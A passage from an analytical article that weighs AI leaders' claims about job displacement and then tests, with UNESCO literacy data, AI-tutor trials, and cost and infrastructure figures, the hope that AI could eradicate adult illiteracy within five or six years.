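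AI may also have lowered the share without replacing anyone. The boom in data centres has brought chip makers enormous profits, which add much more to national income than to wages. A clearer sign of what Korinek describes would be pay falling behind in the occupations where AI does most of the work. Pay growth has stalled in customer service, but young workers' base pay in occupations exposed to AI has mostly kept up.

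### Kai-Fu Lee's higher forecast

Like Hinton, the prominent AI researcher Kai-Fu Lee disagrees with Ng. Lee, who used to run Google in China and founded the AI company 01.AI, predicted in 2019 that AI could displace about 40% of the world's jobs within 15 years. On 2 December 2026 he called that figure "a very conservative estimate", because AI had developed faster than he expected. Ganglani (2026) reports in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%* that Lee thinks analysis, strategy and brainstorming are most at risk. At Ai4, Ng had used brainstorming as an example of something AI does unevenly and people can easily judge.

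Lee sells AI, and his claim that a company could add "10,000 AI workers, each with IQ 300" is the kind of sales talk that Ng complains about. But Ng's charge about open-weight models fits him poorly, because 01.AI has released some of its own. Employment figures so far offer little support for Lee's forecast, which runs until 2034, and he gave no new percentage or date.

A September estimate by the McKinsey Global Institute, which Ganglani also cites, falls between Lee's view and Ng's. The institute expects the US economy to lose about 36 million jobs by 2035 and create about 41 million. The lost jobs equal about a fifth of today's labour force, roughly half of Lee's percentage, and the net gain supports Ng. But McKinsey expects only about one in seven displaced workers to have a smooth path to a new job, so even if Ng is right, many people would need the help that Li wants to give them.

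Lee agrees with Ng that companies will still need people, though for a different reason. AI "can't take accountability", he said, so someone has to direct the AI workers and answer to managers and shareholders for what they do. He called this the most important job in a company. There could be few such jobs, however, if one person can answer for the work of thousands of AI systems.

Lee wants governments to tax the wealth that AI creates and give the money to displaced workers. This addresses Li's problem more directly than education does because it helps even people who can't retrain. It would presumably cost AI entrepreneurs like Lee money. He thinks most countries could afford it, but poor countries would struggle because they have no AI tycoons to tax. The Philippines, where outsourcing employs about 1.8 million people, could lose those wages to AI companies that pay most of their taxes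 elsewhere.

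## Could AI end illiteracy in five or six years?

Li put more hope in education than in taxes that might support people who lose their jobs. WAV Group reports that she hoped to read a headline in five years saying AI had helped the world eradicate illiteracy. UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, has for decades counted the people who can't read, so we can check how realistic that is.

### Who cannot read

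UNESCO calls people literate if they can read and write a simple sentence about their daily life. Most literacy data come from national surveys, according to Our World in Data's *Literacy rates* (2026). Some countries give people a short test, while others just ask whether they can read. Someone can meet UNESCO's standard and still be unable to fill in a job application or follow written health instructions.

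By this definition, 739 million people aged 15 and over were illiterate in 2024, about 12% of the world's adults. UNDP's *The words that change lives* (2026) still used that figure in September. The newspaper To Vima (2026) reports that around 466 million of these adults are women, which is 63% of the total. Light of Truth's *International Literacy Day* (2025), citing a UNESCO fact sheet, reports that 441 million, or six in ten, live in just ten countries.

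The regional rates for 2024, from UN Statistics Division's *Quality education*, show two different problems.

| Region | Literate adults (15 and over) | Literate young people (15–24) |
|---|---|---|
| Oceania, without Australia and New Zealand | 67% | 73% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 69% | 79% |
| Central and Southern Asia | 77% | 94% |
| Europe and Northern America | over 98% | 99% |
| World | 88% | 93% |

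In Central and Southern Asia, nearly all young people can read, so most of those who can't are older people who missed school. In sub-Saharan Africa, one young person in five can't read, and every year more of them reach adulthood.

The true total is probably higher than 739 million, because people may say they can read when they can't, or answer for relatives. *Global literacy landscapes in the digital era* (2025) calls the count an underestimate for this reason. It also reports that 18% of adults tested in 31 developed countries lacked the most basic proficiency in literacy, numeracy and problem-solving. Those tests are much harder than writing one sentence, though, so most of that 18% would count as literate by UNESCO's definition.

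Children who go to school without learning to read are a separate group. Only 58% of children reached the minimum reading standard by the end of primary school in 2019, the latest year with a global estimate, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). In several low-income countries, up to 70% of ten-year-olds can't read a simple sentence, a UNESCO official said in Global Issues' *UNESCO urges a modern rethink of the right to learn* (2025). In 57 countries with comparable data, most of them middle- or high-income, the share of students who met the minimum standard fell from 59% in 2012 to 47% in 2022, UN DESA reports.

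None of these children are among the 739 million, because UNESCO's adult count starts at 15. A seven-year-old who learns to read in 2026 won't be included in the adult figures until 2034. Even if AI transformed the first years of primary school tomorrow, those figures would hardly change by Li's date.

### How fast the number would have to fall

The UNESCO Institute for Statistics (2013) put the number of illiterate adults in 2011 at 773.5 million. Its figure for 2016 was 750 million, according to Global Partnership for Education's *#FundEducation because children need to learn to read and write*. The table compares the falls since then with what Li's hope would require, counting from the keynote in August 2026 and assuming the total is still 739 million.

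| | Fall in illiterate adults per year |
|---|---|
| Average, 2011 to 2024 | 2.7 million |
| Average, 2016 to 2024 | 1.4 million |
| Needed to reach zero by August 2031 | 148 million |
| Needed to reach zero by August 2032 | 123 million |

To reach zero in five years, the world would have to repeat the whole progress of 2011 to 2024 every twelve weeks.

The past averages are rough. The UN Statistics Division earlier gave 754 million for 2024, which differs from the current count by 15 million, more than the entire recorded fall since 2016. But even if illiteracy had been falling ten times as fast as the higher average, that would be less than a quarter of the speed needed to end it by 2032.

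Percentages give a similar answer. Adult literacy rose from 86% in 2015 to 88% in 2024. At that pace, reaching 100% would take another 54 years. Because both percentages are rounded, it could take anywhere from about 35 years to more than a century.

Zero illiteracy may be an unfair target, as even Europe and Northern America haven't reached it. If eradication means that 99% of adults can read, about 62 million would still be illiterate, and the number would have to fall by roughly 135 million a year to get there by 2031. The UN's goal for 2030, literacy for all young people and "a substantial proportion of adults", is more modest than Li's hope, but the world is going to miss that too.

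Adult illiteracy falls slowly because very few adults learn to read. Between 2011 and 2016, the number of illiterate people aged 15 to 24 fell by 21 million, from 123 million to 102 million. The total fell by 23.5 million, so the number over 24 hardly changed. Illiteracy has fallen mainly because countries sent children to school and older generations died.

More people who can't read also join the total each year as they turn 15. Roughly 130 million people reach that age annually, and if 7% of them can't read, as in the wider age group, about 9 million join the total. For the total to fall by under 3 million a year, about 12 million people must leave it, through death or by learning to read. Ending illiteracy by 2031 would mean teaching nearly all children to read before they turn 15. It would also mean teaching several hundred million adults, which no country's school system is set up to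 do. To help with that, AI would have to be good at teaching adults who have never read.

### What AI tutors have taught so far

The best-known trial in a poorer country took place in Edo State, Nigeria. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned pupils in their first year of senior secondary school to a six-week after-school English programme or a control group. The programme used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. According to the World Bank, pupils came twice a week, and a teacher opened each session with a topic from the curriculum and guided them to reason with the chatbot instead of taking shortcuts.

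Pupils in the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to about the 62nd percentile. The gain in English alone was 0.23 standard deviations. De Simone and colleagues equate the results to between one and a half and two years of ordinary schooling. That figure is so high for about a dozen sessions partly because pupils in these schools normally learn little in a year. Some of the gain may have come from the extra lessons and the teacher.

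The Nigerian pupils could already read. One of them says in the World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots* that AI can be anything you want, "depending on the prompt you write". An illiterate person couldn't write that prompt. Girls and pupils who had been doing better to begin with gained the most, and the second result isn't encouraging for people who have never been to school.

Rori, a maths tutor that pupils in Ghana used through WhatsApp, had a somewhat larger effect over a longer period. In a trial of about 1,000 pupils in grades 3 to 9 at 11 schools, those with Rori used it for two half-hour sessions a week for eight months. Their maths scores rose by 0.37 standard deviations more than other pupils' scores. Rori cost about $5 per pupil. But it teaches through text messages, so its pupils also had to be able to read.

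More recent trials have mostly taken place in richer countries, with older students:

- *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, describes a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Human tutors checked every message that the AI drafted and approved 76.4% of them with no more than a tiny edit. Pupils did at least as well as those who chatted with a human tutor.
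- *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports small trials in which British teenagers revised science with an AI tutor and then wrote better long answers than pupils who revised as usual. The follow-up was short, some pupils dropped out, and the tutor's maker paid for the evaluation.
- Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, found gains among university students. (The lead researcher is not Fei-Fei Li.)

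These trials are good evidence that AI can help people who read well to learn something else, but they provide almost no evidence on whether it can teach a 45-year-old farmer to read. A teenager must already be able to read to use a chatbot's maths hints. The British maths trial also relied on an expert, who rewrote nearly a quarter of the chatbot's drafts.

Trials with people who couldn't read are older and used simpler software. From 2017 to 2019, a competition called the Global Learning XPRIZE gave children in about 170 Tanzanian villages tablets with teaching software, and solar power to charge them. At the start, more than 90% of the children couldn't read a single word of Swahili. After 15 months, that share had halved. This is impressive for children who mostly weren't in school, but nearly half of them still couldn't read one word. Today's AI is much better at listening and replying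 than that software was, so it might teach more children to read.

In 2012, the economist Jenny Aker and two colleagues published a randomised trial of adult literacy courses in Niger. In some villages, the course included learning to use a basic mobile phone. Adults in those villages scored 0.19 to 0.25 standard deviations higher in tests than adults who took the same course without phones. Sending text messages gave them a reason to practise. The phones were used alongside classes with a teacher and did not replace them.

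### When the answers come too easily

AI can also make learning worse. Buntz describes a field experiment, published in the journal PNAS, with nearly 1,000 high school maths students in Turkey. Some practised with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints written by teachers, and some with no AI at all. Then everyone took an exam without help.

| Version | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
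|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 with hints | 127% more | No difference |

Students with the plain chatbot probably let it do the work and so learned less. The hints removed that harm, but students who got them did no better in the exam than those who had practised alone, even though they had solved more than twice as many problems in practice. How well students do with AI help is therefore a poor measure of learning, and the number of exercises a company's users complete does not show that they can read.

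Beginners would be particularly at risk of the loss from the plain version. An app that reads a sentence aloud whenever a learner gets stuck will get her through every exercise, but to teach her, it has to wait, give her the first sound, and let her struggle a little. Adults who are tired after work may well prefer the app that reads the sentence out.

### Do tutored children learn twice as fast?

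At Ai4, Hinton said children learn "about twice as fast" with a human tutor as in a class, according to Buntz. His hopes for AI tutors rest partly on this claim.

The idea that tutoring has enormous effects goes back to a 1984 paper by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. He reported that tutored students did two standard deviations better than students in an ordinary class, which put the average tutored student above 98% of the class. But his tutored students also had to master each unit before moving on. That method helps in ordinary classrooms too, so tutoring alone doesn't explain the whole gain.

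Later trials found much smaller effects. Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan reviewed 96 randomised studies of tutoring in 2020 and found an average gain of 0.37 standard deviations, Buntz reports. This puts the average tutored pupil above about 64% of untutored pupils. None of the 96 programmes reproduced Bloom's gain of two standard deviations.

Whether 0.37 means "twice as fast" depends on how much children would have learned without tutoring. If a class normally improves by 0.4 standard deviations in a year, a year of tutoring that adds 0.37 almost doubles the pace, and Hinton is about right. But his rule is least accurate when children are just learning to read, the stage that matters most for literacy, because they improve much faster then. If a beginner normally gains a full standard deviation in a year, the same tutoring makes her only 37% faster.

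It also comes from trials of human tutors, usually on top of normal lessons. A child may work harder for an adult who comes every week and notices when she hasn't practised. Li's argument about motivation applies here, because an AI tutor can follow a child's interests, as Hinton said, but can do little for a learner who has stopped using it.

Even if he were right for everyone, doubling the speed of learning wouldn't be enough, because most illiterate adults aren't taking lessons.

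### Electricity, phones and time

In low-income countries, 27% of people use the internet, compared with 93% in high-income countries, according to UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*. People who can't read are presumably less likely than their neighbours to be online.

Schools are not much better equipped. The UN Statistics Division reports that in the least developed countries, more than half of primary schools have no electricity and around three-quarters lack computers and internet access for teaching. Electricity can spread quickly when governments make it a priority. In Central and Southern Asia, the share of primary schools with power has risen by more than 30 percentage points since 2015, to over 80%, but the worldwide rise was only about 10 points.

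A programme could avoid some of these problems. Adults can charge a phone at a shop or from a small solar panel. An open-weight model small enough to run on a phone would need no internet connection once installed. That is a better argument for such models than most of those in the companies' July letter. But small models make more mistakes than large ones, and beginners are least able to notice them.

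Language is a harder problem. A tutor for people who can't read has to talk and listen, so it needs speech software for the language they speak at home. Developers train that software on recorded speech, which is plentiful for English and Hindi but scarce for thousands of smaller languages. In November 2025 Meta released speech-recognition models for more than 1,600 languages. That was a big step forward, but a reading tutor needs more than a rough transcript, because it has to detect a single misread syllable in a noisy room, perhaps in a dialect the developers never recorded. Many small languages also have very little for people to read after the lessons end.

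The shortage of teachers is the best reason to try AI. In sub-Saharan Africa, 30% to 40% of teachers lack their country's minimum qualifications, according to UN DESA. A good AI tutor could give an untrained teacher a lesson plan and help pupils who have fallen behind. But the Nigerian programme and the British maths trial both relied on a capable adult in charge, and places with the fewest trained teachers will find it hardest to supply one.

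Money is a smaller obstacle than people might expect. At Rori's $5 per learner, a year of tutoring for all 739 million people would cost about $3.7 billion. Donors spent $1.96 billion on scholarships alone in 2024. A $50 phone for each of them would add $37 billion, which is a lot for aid budgets but far less than AI companies are spending on data centres. These figures leave out the cost of paying people to visit villages, recruit learners and fix the phones, which may well be higher than the cost of the software.

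Better AI would help least with adults' lack of time. Only 3% of people aged 25 to 54 worldwide had recently taken part in any education or training, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Quality education*. An adult who needed 300 hours to learn to read and could spare three hours a week would take nearly two years, so she would have to start by the autumn of 2029 to finish before August 2031. If AI halved the hours, she would still need almost a year. Many of the 466 million women would have to fit this around farm work, children and cooking, sometimes in homes where a husband or father controls the phone.

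Some people won't want to learn to read. A 70-year-old who has managed all her life without reading may reasonably think she has better uses for 300 hours. A campaign to end illiteracy has to persuade her too.

### Listening instead of reading

AI can already help her without teaching her to read. She could photograph a letter from the clinic, ask her phone what it says, and hear an answer in her own language. The software turns her question into text, reads the photograph, works out a reply and speaks it. Much the same technology threatens call-centre jobs. She could learn to use it in an afternoon rather than two years.

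AI could let people use speech for many of the everyday tasks that UNDP lists as reading, such as checking a price, following a text message or reviewing a document before signing it. People who can't read often now ask a child or a neighbour for help, but that person may be out or may not understand the document, and will learn anything private in it. A phone could give them more privacy if they don't have to share it. It might also let them take jobs that require following written instructions.

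The hardest case is using a phone to read a document before signing it. Someone who can't read has to trust what the phone tells her about a loan because she can't check the page herself, and a wrong interest rate could cost her a year's income. She could ask a second app, but it may make the same mistake. She also loses access to everything written when the battery dies.

Voice tools might also weaken people's desire to learn to read. The Turkish students had a tool that did the work for them and ended up less able to do it alone. Designers could build a tool that teaches reading instead, for example by highlighting each word as it speaks and then asking the user to try a short one herself. But people who only want to know what the clinic said might not put up with this.

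Voice tools would not lower UNESCO's count of illiterate people, because a woman who can ask her phone about any document still can't write a sentence about her day. By 2031 they could plausibly make life easier for tens of millions of people like her, since they require a phone and a language the software understands, but no teacher and very little time. Teaching all of these people to read by then is not plausible, even with much better AI than today's.
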